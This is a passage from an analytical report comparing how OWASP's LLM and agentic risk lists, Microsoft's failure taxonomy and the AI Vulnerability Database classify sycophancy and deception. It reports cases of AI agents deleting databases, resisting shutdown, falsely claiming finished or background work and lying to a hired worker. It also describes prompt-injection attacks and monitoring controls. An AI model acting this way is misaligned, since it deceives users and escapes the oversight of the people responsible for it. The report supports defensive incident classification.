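Under the coverage test, then, Misinformation is an effect-only category for sycophancy, and it doesn't cover pure praise at all.

### Deception under the same entry

GPT-5.2's false claim that it was working on a task in the background fits the 2025 and 2026 definitions of misinformation, since a user could easily believe it and wait for work that will never arrive. But the listed causes, which are hallucination, biased data, incomplete information and ambiguous prompts, don't explain it well. They are reasons a model might get something wrong, whereas deception in OpenAI's sense is a different kind of failure and needs a different fix.

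Of the 2025 examples, misrepresentation of expertise comes closest to describing deceptive behavior. OWASP describes a model that gives "the illusion of understanding complex topics", misleading users about its expertise. This would include a model that hides its uncertainty, which would count as deception under Shi and colleagues' broad definition if the model did it systematically. But the label applies to single mistakes as well as regular patterns, and it applies whether or not the model is hiding uncertainty.

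Neither "sycophancy" nor "deception" appears in the 2023–24 or 2025 entry. The 2026 definition and causes, as reported by Infosecurity Magazine, don't use either word, but the 2026 document also includes attack scenarios and further guidance that could. A filer would need to search the full document before recording that the 2026 edition doesn't mention them.

### Excessive Agency and Prompt Injection

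Excessive Agency, third on the 2026 list, also applies without an attacker. It covers damaging actions that result from unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output, and Respan adds that it applies whatever made the model misbehave. The root causes are too much functionality, too many permissions and too much autonomy. For example, an assistant that only needs to read a mailbox may also be able to send email.

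A sycophantic agent could cause the kind of failure that OWASP calls Excessive Agency. Suppose a user wrongly insists that a database is only a test copy, and the agent goes along and deletes the company's customer records. The category fits because the agent could delete the records without anyone else's confirmation. But a record of the incident under this category would cover the agent's permissions, and it would look much the same if the agent had misread the database's name or obeyed an instruction hidden in a web page.

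Excessive Agency doesn't cover sycophancy in a model that can only chat. The category is also a poor fit for "calculator hacking", where GPT-5.1 used a browser tool for arithmetic and presented this as a search. The model was allowed to use the browser, and the action itself did no damage. The problem was that the model misrepresented what it used the tool for, and removing permissions wouldn't address that.

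Prompt Injection is a more surprising candidate for covering sycophancy. In the 2023–24 edition, it required an attacker manipulating the model with crafted input. The 2026 definition, as reported by Infosecurity Magazine, also includes input from a legitimate user that changes the model's behavior in ways the developer didn't intend. Read literally, this could cover a user who complains about an answer and gets a more flattering one. Anthropic found that sycophancy was twice as common in conversations where people pushed back.

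Sycophancy would still fit poorly under the prompt injection entry. Prompt injection is a problem because a model can mistake material it reads for instructions, and a user who disagrees with an answer may not have given any instruction. The entry also wouldn't explain sycophancy in the first reply, before the user has objected to anything.

The project leaders' main advice is to assume that people will fool the model and to design the system so that "nothing important breaks" when they do. ReversingLabs, a software security company, reports that all ten entries reflect this approach. The approach suits agents with powerful tools, since developers can restrict what the tools do. It offers much less protection against bad advice in a conversation, where the reply itself causes the harm.

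Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize and a critic of the approach, told ReversingLabs that nobody can approve an agent's behavior in advance, because the agent generates it afresh each time it runs. He recommends detecting failures quickly and tracing their causes, and fears that security teams will just add more approval steps. His argument applies well to behavioral tendencies such as sycophancy, which teams have to detect by measuring how a model behaves over many conversations.

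### How incidents entered the ranking

OWASP ranked the risks in earlier editions entirely by practitioners' votes. For the 2026 edition, the project also collected records of 7,714 incidents and built classifiers to sort them. According to Steve Wilson, the project's founder, 6,639 of the records, or 86%, had enough detail to classify. Votes made up three-quarters of the weight in the ranking and incidents one-quarter.

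In the 2026 document, the project leaders explained that they gave the votes more weight because the list is meant to express a consensus, and they didn't want one noisy year of data to override the judgment of hundreds of practitioners. But they wanted the data to count enough to move an entry when it disagreed sharply with the votes.

Misinformation had the widest gap between its rank in the practitioner vote, near the bottom, and its rank in the incident record, near the top. It finished seventh, up from ninth in 2025. The incident data made only a modest difference because the vote had three times the weight. For example, a hypothetical entry ranked ninth in the vote and second in the incident record would have a weighted average of 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 2 = 7.25. OWASP may have combined scores rather than ranks, but any formula with these weights will give a result fairly close to the vote.

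Prompt injection stayed first, although it would have dropped out of the top ten on raw incident counts. The project leaders attribute the low count to security teams working hard to stop prompt injection, so that fewer successful attacks reach public databases. This is plausible, but it also means that a low count can be read as evidence of either good defenses or a small risk. For sycophancy, a low count could also mean that satisfied users don't report it.

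The vote and the data largely agreed on Excessive Agency, and that agreement helped it climb from sixth to third. Michael Bargury, co-founder of Zenity, which supports the project, said in OWASP's announcement that the two agreed most clearly on this risk.

### What the incident record shows about behavior

The misinformation result is good evidence that a security list should include failures other than break-ins. The project leaders, quoted by Invicti, say that confident wrong answers lead to wrong actions more often than voters assumed. Advait Patel, a security engineer who created another OWASP project, told ReversingLabs that the vote reflects what practitioners worry about, while the incidents reflect what has caused real harm.

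But the result doesn't show how much of that harm came from sycophancy or deception. An invented court case, a false claim of finished work and an honest mistake could all count as misinformation. An incident count also doesn't give a rate, because nobody knows the total number of conversations from which the incidents came. Some failures are also much easier to document than others. A lawyer who submits invented cases leaves evidence in a public court file, but someone who quits their job after a chatbot encourages them to may never tell anyone about the chatbot.

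The choice of sources could also have affected the ranking. Wilson told ReversingLabs that the records came from public vulnerability databases and an AI-harm database. A vulnerability database probably contains mostly exploitable flaws, while a harm database is more likely to include chatbots that mislead people without any attack. Misinformation would probably rank higher if OWASP took a larger share of its records from the harm database. ReversingLabs doesn't name the databases or give the share from each.

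It also doesn't explain how the classifiers chose a category or how often they were wrong. Prompt injection could drop out of the top ten only if the project counted more than ten categories. Some of the extra categories may have been topics that OWASP considered adding to the list but folded into existing entries instead. Respan names four such topics: attacks hidden in images or audio, substituted model files, fine-tuning that removes safety behavior, and insecure code from coding assistants. None of the four concerns flattery or a model that misreports its actions.

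If the classifiers had no category for sycophancy, they may well have classified a record of a chatbot encouraging someone's delusions as Misinformation. Researchers could test this by labeling the behavior in a random sample of the Misinformation records. A few hundred records would give a reasonable estimate of how many involved sycophancy or deception.

OWASP merged those four topics into other entries to avoid fragmenting the list with thin new categories. By the same reasoning, sycophancy is more likely to get a paragraph under Misinformation than its own entry. Even a paragraph would help, provided it covered misplaced praise as well as false statements.

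The public dataset *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* could be mistaken for OWASP's corpus because the two are similar in size. It indexes more than 7,000 publicly disclosed incidents, which its curators have mapped to the OWASP lists, ATLAS and a NIST risk framework. The similar size isn't enough to show that the two are the same or that one was a source for the other, and the dataset's description doesn't link them. Its contents are described as security incidents, while OWASP's corpus also drew on a database of AI harms.

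The index is still useful for finding precedents. Users can filter entries by severity and OWASP category, but the main table has no column for the model's behavior, so someone looking for sycophancy would have to read titles and descriptions. The index's LLM categories follow the 2025 edition, so a search for misinformation has to use LLM09 instead of the current number, LLM07.

### Mappings to other frameworks

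A mapping translates the categories of one list into those of another. The 2025 edition had separate framework links for each entry. For 2026, OWASP replaced them with one appendix that maps all ten risks to nine frameworks and states which version of each it used. According to Invicti, the nine are:

- MITRE's ATLAS, ATT&CK and CWE
- NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and AI 600-1, its companion document on generative AI
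- OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, GenAI Data Security list and AI Vulnerability Scoring System
- the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix

A mapping to another framework can help a team find related entries, but it can't make that framework cover what its definitions exclude. For example, ATLAS covers one of the two scenarios in the 2025 Misinformation entry, in which attackers publish malicious packages under names that coding assistants invent. No ATLAS technique fits the other scenario, the inaccurate medical chatbot, because it involves no attacker.

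The same would be true of a sycophancy case that qualifies as misinformation. A filer who follows a mapping from Misinformation to an ATLAS technique will reach an entry that requires an adversary. CWE-1426 would fit better if the application failed to check the model's answer. Anyone who uses the appendix should read the mapped entry's definition before copying its number into a report.

Stating the versions makes the appendix easier to check later, but it doesn't keep the mapping current, since ATLAS changes every month.

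OWASP also publishes a separate, much larger mapping, the *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (September 1, 2026), which links 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including the EU AI Act. It is meant to help organizations find suitable controls and gaps in their coverage. It could give false reassurance about sycophancy, because a company might adopt every control listed for misinformation, pass an audit on that basis and still have a chatbot that praises bad plans. Since both mappings come from OWASP, a report that relies on one should give its title and date.

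## The OWASP list for AI agents: misaligned and deceptive behavior as a named risk

One of the nine frameworks in that appendix is OWASP's own Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a separate list for AI agents. Its last entry, ASI10 Rogue Agents, covers agents that act deceptively, even if nobody attacked them. Neither ATLAS nor the LLM list has an entry like it. But ASI10 applies only to agents, and a lot of flattery and deception happens in plain conversation.

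### Why OWASP published a second list

OWASP (2025) dates the list December 9, 2025, and calls it the 2026 edition. The LLM list already had an entry on Excessive Agency, but Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario explain in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* that the project wanted to go deeper into the security of agents, which had developed quickly from chatbots into systems that plan and carry out whole workflows.

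*Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) gives an example based on EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot. An attacker sends a company an email containing a hidden instruction. When an employee asks Copilot to summarize the thread, Copilot also sends earlier emails and their attachments outside the company. A model that could only write text might have produced a bad summary but couldn't have sent anything.

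Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a guide from a security vendor, describes the split between the lists in similar terms. The LLM list treats a model as a component that receives input and produces output, while the agentic list treats it as an actor with delegated authority. The distinction depends on how a model is used, so the same model can be a component in a help desk's chat window and an actor in a program that issues refunds. The refund program can fall under both lists.

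Most of the agentic list deals with attacks, such as hidden instructions that redirect an agent (ASI01) or false memories that an attacker plants (ASI06). Cascading Failures (ASI08), however, can start with an ordinary mistake. In one of Sotiropoulos's examples, a security agent misreads harmless traffic as an attack, and other agents respond by shutting down parts of the network. The entries most relevant to flattery and deception are ASI09 (Human-Agent Trust Exploitation) and ASI10.

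### Whether a rogue agent has to be a compromised one

*Rogue agents*, a lesson from the security company Snyk, restates the definition of ASI10. Rogue agents are "malicious or compromised" agents that deviate from their intended function or authorized scope and act harmfully, deceptively or parasitically among people or other agents. Each action may look reasonable by itself, but the overall pattern of actions is harmful.

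Secondary accounts disagree about what "compromised" implies. Auth0, which sells login software, says the entry is about compromised agents. Zealynx's *OWASP ASI10 Explained* calls it the umbrella item for misalignment, including reward hacking (scoring well on a measure without doing what it was meant to measure) and deceptive compliance. Someone filing a case would have to show that an attacker had interfered with the agent under Auth0's reading, but only what the agent did under Zealynx's.

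OWASP's own material favors Zealynx. The launch post by Sotiropoulos and colleagues associates ASI10 with "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action" and cites a case at the software company Replit in which an agent deleted a database without being attacked. Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the list, describes a rogue agent as "misaligned or compromised", and his slides list behavioral drift as a possible cause alongside repeated injections and compromised components. The OWASP document also gives the example of a cost-optimizing agent that deletes backups, which Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* repeats. An agent could do this without any tampering, because deleting backups does cut costs.

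According to PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10*, an outside compromise "can initiate the drift", but the entry is about how the agent behaves afterward. The word "can" allows for other causes.

ASI10 doesn't require a prior compromise, and it passes the coverage test as a named category for deception by an agent. The best evidence for the narrower reading is a one-line summary in Sotiropoulos's slides, on a page marked "Release Candidate", which refers to "compromised or malicious agents". Even that wording includes malicious agents that haven't been compromised. "Malicious" is an awkward word for a model that learned bad habits in training, and a strict reader could insist on proof of bad intent. But the cost optimizer, one of OWASP's own examples, had no evident ill will either, so "malicious" has to describe conduct for the example to fit.

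Anyone filing an incident under "Rogue Agents" still has to show that the agent departed from its intended function. GPT-5.1's "calculator hacking", in which it disguised arithmetic as a search, seems to qualify on a literal reading. The harm was trivial, but the definition lists acting deceptively as an alternative to acting harmfully. Filing it under this category would probably still meet some resistance.

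Sycophancy is harder to classify under ASI10. An agent that agrees with a user's bad instruction may be following the user's instructions exactly as its operator asked. ASI10 would clearly apply only if the agent exceeded its scope or misled someone.

### What the recommended controls would catch

Snyk's lesson explains the controls through a fictional agent called Indexer, which maintains a company's internal search index. Indexer reads a planted document, written like an ordinary memo, that describes engagement as the best sign of a document's value. It then starts ranking documents by engagement, so security advisories, which few people open, disappear from search results. Indexer never exceeds its technical permissions, and investigators find no policy violation.

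Snyk's main remedy is a manifest, a machine-readable statement of which inputs an agent should use, how it should use its tools and what it should produce. Software then blocks actions outside the manifest, even when the agent has permission to take them. Other agents, which Snyk calls watchdogs, look for unusual behavior. If an agent goes rogue, operators need a kill switch and a saved copy of its state to work out whether it drifted or somebody compromised it. Snyk acknowledges that manifests describing intent are an emerging practice and that most teams have never written one.

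These controls are better suited to an agent whose behavior changes than to one that has misled people at a steady rate since its release, because the second agent's normal behavior already includes the deception. A watchdog that learned what was normal from GPT-5.2 Thinking's traffic, including its deceptive replies, might never raise an alarm. A team would need to compare the agent's behavior with a standard of honesty instead of with its own past behavior.

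False reports are easier to detect in agents than in chatbots because agents' tool calls leave a record, which a monitor can compare with what the agent told the user. If an agent reports that all the tests passed and the log shows that it never ran them, the mismatch is evidence of a false report, whatever the agent's motive. This comparison can't detect praise for a bad business plan, because the praise doesn't contradict any logged action.

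### Who exploits the user's trust

ASI09 is about people who trust an agent too much. In his one-line summary, Sotiropoulos attributes the exploitation of this trust to attackers, who use deception, emotional manipulation or fake explanations to get people to approve unsafe or fraudulent actions. In his example, a copilot tells a finance employee that a payment is safe because it has verified the policy requirements. A poisoned memory has influenced that check, and the employee approves the fraudulent payment.

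Other accounts of the entry are broader. SecureFlag's *Human-Agent Trust Exploitation Vulnerability in LLM* attributes the exploitation to "attackers or unsafe designs". SC Media's *OWASP guides defenders on the new risks posed by AI agents*, produced in partnership with the OWASP project, reports a warning in the document that agents themselves can manipulate people by exploiting their deference to authority and apparent expertise. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI09* lists opaque reasoning and the lack of a confirmation step before a sensitive action among the common patterns. Both are design flaws that can do harm without an attacker.

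In *Preventing Human-Agent Trust Exploitation in AI Agents*, software developer Velida goes further and treats ASI09 as mainly about users harmed by relying on an agent's output. Velida imagines a health agent that reports a 23% improvement in a user's sleep. The agent may have made up the number or compared a 30-day month with a 28-day one, but the user skips a doctor's appointment because of it.

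So the exploiter can be an attacker or the agent itself, including an agent that is just badly designed. Anyone reporting a case with no attacker should explain that the agent can be the exploiter, because a reader who knows only the one-line summary may reject the report.

ASI09 can cover the extra trust that people put in sycophantic models, which the Misinformation entry leaves out. PointGuard AI's patterns include emotional manipulation, in which humanlike cues persuade users to disclose secrets or do something unsafe. If an investment agent praises a user's judgment before asking them to approve a risky trade, and the praise helps win the approval, the case fits ASI09 fairly well.

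ASI09 still doesn't describe sycophancy. The entry would also apply if the agent had won the user over with a fake credential, but not if it had offered the praise and asked for nothing. Under the coverage test, ASI09 is an effect-only category for sycophancy, although it records more of the mechanism than Misinformation does. It is closer to a named category for deception, since its patterns include fake explanations.

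Evidence for an ASI09 case is easy to lose. PointGuard AI points out that the person performs the final action, so an audit may show only that an employee approved a payment. The filer needs to save both the transaction log and the conversation that led to the approval.

### The earlier entry on deceptive behavior

OWASP had already named deception in a longer taxonomy of threats to agents. Version 1.1 of that taxonomy, *Agentic AI* (2025), lists 17 threats, including T7, Misaligned & Deceptive Behaviors. In the main table, T7 covers agents that carry out harmful or disallowed actions through deceptive reasoning or by misinterpreting their goals. It arises when agents develop misaligned strategies "without direct malicious input". OWASP distinguishes T7 from hallucination, saying the behavior comes from advanced reasoning and not just random error.

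That is the clearest statement in any of these OWASP documents that a model can deceive without an attacker. But the same document defines T7 differently a few pages later, in a guide to identifying threats. There, the behavior occurs when attackers exploit prompt injection "or AI's tendency to bypass constraints to achieve goals". A filer whose case has no attacker can rely on either definition, since the guide makes an attacker optional, but the table is the better one to quote because its definition doesn't mention an attacker.

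OWASP gives five scenarios for T7:

- A stock-trading agent puts profit targets ahead of ethical and regulatory limits.
- An agent manipulates its system's availability targets so that nobody shuts it down.
- An agent hires a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots, by falsely claiming to have impaired vision.
- A simulated military drone reportedly treats an operator's order to abort as an obstacle to its mission.
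- An agent trades shares using inside information about a merger.

Only the CAPTCHA scenario describes a false statement to a person, and that person is a hired stranger, not the agent's user. The other scenarios are mainly about agents that break rules to reach a goal. Someone reporting a case of an agent lying to its own user would rely more on the definition than on the scenarios.

OWASP also applies T7 to sample products, and one of these examples comes close to sycophancy. An agent that runs a home's security cameras puts "user convenience" ahead of security and approves suspicious access requests to avoid complaints. Like a sycophantic chatbot, it tries to please the user at the expense of the user's interests, but it does so by granting access rather than by flattery. In one of the other two T7 examples, an attacker makes a copilot leak data behind a normal-looking email summary. In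 the other, an attacker exploits an expense system's preference for speed.

Two other threats in the taxonomy resemble the later Top 10 entries more closely in name:

| Entry | Cause, as described | Does it cover a case with no attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| T7 Misaligned & Deceptive Behaviors | The agent's own strategies; in the guide, also attackers | Yes |
| T13 Rogue Agents in Multi-Agent Systems | Malicious or compromised agents that adversaries introduce or that arise from compromised components | Probably not |
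| T15 Human Manipulation | Attackers who make an agent mislead its users | No, although the introduction also mentions agents that exploit trust |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | Attackers or unsafe designs | Yes |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | Compromise, drift or misalignment | Yes |

The Top 10 does not use T7's title. Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe version 1.1 of the taxonomy as synchronized with the new list, but the taxonomy has no table matching its threats to the ASI entries. Judging by content, ASI10 covers most of T7 but takes its name from T13. The combined entry keeps the idea that an agent can go wrong by itself, but its title suggests an intruder or a mutiny. It also gives less prominence to the explicit contrast with hallucination, which matters to anyone trying to tell a lie from a mistake.

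OWASP didn't withdraw T7, so a filer can cite it together with ASI10. Citing both is worth doing for deception, because T7 has the clearer wording and ASI10 is on the better-known list.

The same incident can be classified differently depending on whether a category describes a cause or a behavior. In December 2025, OWASP used the Replit deletion as an example of a supply chain attack in its taxonomy and of a rogue agent in its launch post.

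T7's recommended defenses are more specific to deception than Snyk's controls for ASI10. They include checking whether an agent behaves consistently, using separate models to verify its statements, and red teaming to find mismatches between its outputs and the expected reasoning. OWASP says the threat is at an early stage and refers readers to work by Anthropic and OpenAI. The more detailed playbook is less helpful because its stated goal is mostly to stop attackers from manipulating the agent. However, it does recommend flagging replies that influence people's decisions in unintended ways, which a team could reasonably use to justify testing for sycophancy.

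Sotiropoulos plays down the more dramatic interpretations of T7. On one slide, he puts "deceptive" in quotation marks, writes that this is "not a Terminator Movie" and cites OpenAI research on how rewarding models for supplying answers makes hallucination worse. If deceptive behavior can come from ordinary training pressure, a filer doesn't need to prove that the agent had a secret plan.

### Microsoft's taxonomy of agent failures

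Microsoft published a comparable taxonomy in April 2025. *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) presents it as covering both safety and security failures. Its scope is wider than that of the catalog of security failures that Microsoft worked on with MITRE and others in 2020, which became ATLAS. According to a press account, *AI Agents Fail in Novel Ways, Put Businesses at Risk* (2025), the failures could lead agents to act for an attacker, make bad decisions or harm the user. Bad decisions and harm to users can occur without an attack.

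However, nearly all the new failure modes that Microsoft emphasized were attacks, such as compromising an agent, impersonating one or inserting a rogue agent into a system. Microsoft's rogue agent is an intruder, while the rogue agent in OWASP's ASI10 can be a company's own agent that has gone wrong. A search for "rogue agent" across both taxonomies will therefore return cases that have little in common.

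Version 2.0 moved further toward security. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) adds seven failure modes, and none describes an agent that flatters or deceives people on its own. Goal Hijacking comes closest, but it requires adversarial instructions that appear to be part of the agent's task. In Capability / Architecture Disclosure, an agent is too open about its tools or internal instructions, often revealing them just because someone asked.

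Microsoft's method probably explains much of this. The company based the update on 12 months of red teaming, which mostly reveals what attacks can do. The gap between votes and incidents for Misinformation on OWASP's LLM list is consistent with this explanation. A taxonomy built from ordinary usage logs would likely contain more failures that nobody provoked.

Microsoft's red teams most consistently exploited failures in human approval, where a person must confirm an agent's action before it goes ahead. This weakness also matters for deceptive agents. Part of the problem is that the agent may write the description the person reads. Microsoft recommends generating approval messages from the underlying tool calls instead. This would help against an agent that misdescribes its actions for any reason, including one that nobody has attacked. It is a better defense for ASI09 than telling employees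 to be more skeptical.

Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* acknowledges that an agent can be "working as designed" and still do things a person would be unlikely to approve. It attributes this to unclear boundaries, broad permissions and loosely governed tools. Those are all problems with the system around the model, and fixing them would limit what a deceptive agent could do without making it more honest.

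### What is left for a chatbot that only talks

OWASP's agentic list covers systems that plan, act and make decisions across workflows. It excludes chatbots that only produce text, even if that text is misleading. A chatbot's false statements fall under LLM07:2026 Misinformation in OWASP's LLM list, but neither list has a category for flattery that contains no false statements.

The boundary is less clear in practice because many chatbots now have memory, web search and other tools, which are among the features OWASP uses to describe an agent. Classifying a case by whether the tools played a part in it is more defensible than arguing that every such product belongs on the agentic list. If the same conversation would have done the same harm with every tool switched off, the model was working as a component, and the LLM list applies.

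GPT-5.2's false claim to be working in the background is a borderline case because the claim was about an action, but the model used no tool to make it. If the product can run background tasks, users depend on such reports to know what their agent is doing, so a false one is reasonable evidence for ASI10. Misinformation is the safer label if the product can only chat, since there was no task to misreport.

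The boundary can separate two nearly identical cases of sycophancy. Suppose the model that praised the café plan could also submit a loan application. If it flattered the owner and then asked them to approve the loan, the case would fit ASI09. If the model could only chat, and the same praise led the owner to take out the loan at a bank, the agentic list wouldn't cover the case, even though the debt would be just as large.

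## The AI Vulnerability Database: security, ethics and performance

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) can include both versions of the café case because it requires neither an attacker nor an agent. AVID aims to cover failures in security, ethics and performance, so sycophancy and deception both fall within its scope. However, none of its closest categories describes either behavior, so someone filing a report has to choose among labels such as Accuracy and Psychological Safety.

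### Reports and vulnerabilities

In AVID's *Database*, a vulnerability is a recurring failure mode and a report is one occurrence of it. A behavioral tendency is a recurring failure mode almost by definition, so a sycophancy rate confirmed by several evaluations would seem to count as a vulnerability, with each evaluation attached as a report. AVID treated gender bias this way in 2022.

When AVID rebuilt its database in 2026, it decided to keep all new submissions as reports "for the time being", because the community has no agreed definition of an AI vulnerability. A team can still file evidence of sycophancy or deception, but AVID won't yet list the tendency itself as a vulnerability.

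The type of AVID report depends on the evidence. One flattering reply would be an Issue. Several similar complaints about one model would be an Advisory, which is also qualitative but rests on multiple incidents. A sycophancy rate would be a Measurement, or a Detection if a threshold or statistical test marks it as critical. The March 2026 copy of the database has only five Detections, all from 2022 and all about bias, so a team that wanted to file a sycophancy rate as a Detection would have to choose and defend its own threshold.

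### The original taxonomy

AVID's taxonomy sorts failures by effect into three domains: Security, Ethics and Performance. It also sorts them by stage of development, from Business Understanding (L01) to Deployment (L06).

The Security codes mostly concern attacks and leaks. AVID's *Schema* gives the example of S0601, Ingest Poisoning, and also lists two Ethics codes, E0101 (Group Fairness) and E0301 (Toxicity). AVID's *Performance* sets out that domain in full:

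- **P0100 Data issues:** data drift (P0101), concept drift (P0102), data entanglement (P0103), data quality issues (P0104) and feedback loops (P0105)
- **P0200 Model issues:** resilience/stability (P0201), generalization to unfamiliar data (P0202), scaling (P0203) and accuracy (P0204)
- **P0300 Privacy:** anonymization (P0301), randomization (P0302) and encryption (P0303)
- **P0400 Safety:** psychological (P0401), physical (P0402), socioeconomic (P0403) and environmental safety (P0404)

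The AI Vulnerability Database classifies user safety under Performance, although someone filing a case because a chatbot's flattery hurt a person would probably look under Ethics first.

Five of the Performance codes could apply to some part of a sycophancy case.

| Code | AVID's description | Fit with sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| P0204 Accuracy | Performance reflects realistic expectations | Covers wrong answers that please the user, but not praise |
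| P0201 Resilience/stability | Small changes in input don't affect outputs | Covers answers that change with the user's opinion |
| P0105 Feedback loops | Unaccounted-for effects of an AI on future data collection | Describes a possible cause |
| P0401 Psychological safety | Safety from unwanted content, such as NSFW material | Poor, because users usually welcome flattery |
| P0403 Socioeconomic safety | Safety from harm to job prospects or social status | Covers some results of bad advice |

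P0201 is the most useful of these, although its name doesn't suggest flattery. If a model praises the café budget when the user presents it as their own work but criticizes it when the user says it is a stranger's, a small change in the input has changed the output. P0201 applies even when the praise contains no false statement, a case that OWASP's Misinformation entry misses. But it would also apply to a model that changed its answer because of a typo, so only the free text can show that the answer moved toward what the user wanted to hear.

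P0105 could describe part of what happened to GPT-4o in April 2025, if users gave flattering replies a thumbs-up and OpenAI then trained on those ratings. It would fit a developer's explanation of the cause better than a user's report of the behavior.

Even fewer categories fit deception. GPT-5.2's false claim to be working in the background could go under Accuracy, since it gave the user an unrealistic expectation of what the model was doing. The Ethics domain also has a subcategory called "deliberative misinformation", which sounds closer to lying. But 0DIN, a bug bounty program for generative AI, cites it for two problems that don't involve a model misleading people by itself: prompt injection and content manipulation, where an attacker corrupts what a model learns or produces.

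0DIN lists this subcategory as E0507, but that code may not match AVID's. 0DIN also lists toxicity as E0505 and scaling as P0600, while AVID's documentation lists them as E0301 and P0203. AVID's Ethics page is the safer source for anyone filing a report.

Under the coverage test, AVID has effect-only categories for both sycophancy and deception. It covers them better than ATLAS does because none of its five Performance codes requires an attacker.

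### What an Ethics or Performance label changes

AVID keeps Ethics and Performance cases in the same database as software flaws, with the same numbering and four report types. For example, the record closest to sycophancy, AVID-2026-R0188, describes a test of whether Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, would refute false claims (AVID, 2026). AVID put it under Performance, with the code P0204 for Accuracy.

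The record has fields for the test, the results, the model, its developer and its deployer (the company that ran the model for the test). It also has fields for the report type, the date and the development stage. Listing the developer and deployer separately would help in a sycophancy case, since a company that builds a chatbot on someone else's model can make it more flattering with its own instructions.

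The Kimi record has no severity score, although AVID records can include scores from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). CVSS rates how an attacker gets in and what they can then read, change or disable, so little of it applies to a model that agrees too readily. The closest thing to a grade in the record is a colored dot beside each pass rate.

The lack of a CVSS score probably affects who acts on a report about sycophancy. According to AVID, security teams think in CVSS scores, policy teams in regulatory categories and machine learning engineers in lifecycle stages. A security team that works through reports in order of CVSS score may never reach an unscored one. An auditor who browses AVID by effect is more likely to find it.

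AVID intends its lifecycle view for developers, but a record's stage can mislead them. AVID lists the Kimi record under Evaluation (L05), which seems to be the stage when testers found the problem, not the stage that caused it. If someone labeled the GPT-4o update the same way, a developer looking under Model Development (L04) for training mistakes would miss it, even though a training signal was part of the cause.

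A filer can assign codes from more than one domain. AVID gave its record of the Tay incident a Security code for the poisoning and two Ethics codes for what the chatbot then posted. A case in which an attacker planted false memories to make a chatbot flatter someone could likewise have both a Security and a Performance code. Ordinary sycophancy wouldn't warrant a Security code, even to attract a security team's attention.

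### The 2026 rebuild

AVID used to cover all kinds of machine learning. Its older records describe a security robot that fell into a fountain and a scheduling algorithm that allegedly caused money problems for Starbucks employees, among other incidents. Since the rebuild, it has covered only general-purpose AI, which it divides into open-weight generative models, closed systems such as ChatGPT and the GPT series, developer tools, and complete applications and agents. AVID kept the old records as legacy entries, with a note about their broader scope.

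The narrower scope does no harm to a sycophancy case, since the behavior occurs mostly in the systems that AVID kept. But the rebuild also brought in a lot of conventional security material. AVID added 277 reports from these sources:

- CVEs in the AI supply chain, collected by the security company Mileva
- test results from garak and Inspect AI, two tools for evaluating models, and jailbreak scans from 0DIN
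- CVEs for the agent OpenClaw
- failures reported by Wiz, The Browser Company and Mindgard

Most of the groups on this list look for ways to break into systems or bypass their protections. When AVID announced the rebuild, it argued that many consequential AI failures now happen at the level of the whole system. Its three examples all have a software component that can be patched: a flaw in DB-GPT that exposes files outside the intended folder, a way around access controls in Lunary, and a prompt injection that let an attacker run code in GPT Academic.

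The rebuild also created the Taxonomy Library. AVID once mapped every record to the AVID taxonomy, but now treats that taxonomy as one of several. Users can sort the same records by AVID's categories, CVSS scores, ATLAS techniques or a scheme of their own.

The library uses MISP, a standard format for tagging information about security threats. Each tag has a namespace (the taxonomy), a predicate (a broad category) and a value (a narrower one). The Kimi test's tag is "avid-effect:performance:P0204". Contributors add a taxonomy by writing a file in this format and submitting it to AVID's public repository.

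AVID explicitly allows organizations to bring their own frameworks and map its records to them, which gives a filer an option that none of the other lists has offered so far. A group of researchers could publish a small taxonomy of behavioral tendencies, with a tag such as "tendency:sycophancy:unearned-praise", and apply it to AVID's records without waiting for AVID to change its own categories.

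Users can find a record through a taxonomy only if someone has mapped the record to it. A team that browses AVID by ATLAS technique wouldn't find an ordinary sycophancy report, since no technique fits it. AVID aims to have everyone work from the same evidence, but with a library of taxonomies, each team might end up seeing only the failures it already looks for.

### What the records contain

The March 2026 copy of the database has 740 reports, the newest dated March 17, and 39 legacy vulnerabilities. It already has 707 reports numbered 2026, so AVID evidently kept adding them quickly after the first 277. Judging by their numbers, most of the later ones are garak scans.

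Those scans make up 511 of the 740 reports, or 69%. Another 93 reports describe software flaws with CVE numbers, 66 describe jailbreak or prompt injection tactics, and 30 give results from Inspect AI. The remaining 40 include reports on exposed databases and on coding agents that attackers can trick into running code, as well as the older reports on bias.

A search of all the titles for sycophancy and deception finds very little.

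| Search term | Titles | What they describe |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, flattery | 0 | – |
| Honest, honesty | 2 | Tests for gender bias that use a metric called HONEST |
| Deception, deceptive | 2 | Jailbreak tactics |
| Manipulation | 1 | A ZIP file that crashes a security scanner |
| Misleading | 6 | Tests of whether a model refutes false claims |

The two jailbreak tactics are named "Deceptive Forensic Context" (R0066) and "Screenplay Deception" (R0077). In both, the deceiver seems to be the person writing the prompt.

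Relevant garak scans are hard to find by title, because each title gives only a model and the name of a test. The Kimi record's title, for example, contains "misleading.FalseAssertion", a term that only someone who already knew garak would think to search for. Someone looking for a precedent should therefore go through garak's list of tests first and then search AVID for the relevant names.

One legacy vulnerability, AVID-2023-V026, concerns ChatGPT giving false or incomplete references to scientific literature. It is a partial precedent for covering deception, because OpenAI counts fabricated citations as deception in its monitoring of GPT-5.2. But OpenAI's definition requires that the model's reasoning contradict the references, and the title doesn't show whether it did. No title describes a model that misreports its own actions.

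Report R0224 describes a software flaw in OpenClaw that resembles deception. On macOS, the program can cut short a confirmation message, which may hide what the agent is about to execute. The user ends up with a false idea of what the agent is doing, much as GPT-5.2's user did. OpenClaw's developers can fix the message in the code, and anyone can check that the fix works, but OpenAI can't correct a model's tendency to deceive by editing a line of code, or confirm the correction with a single test.

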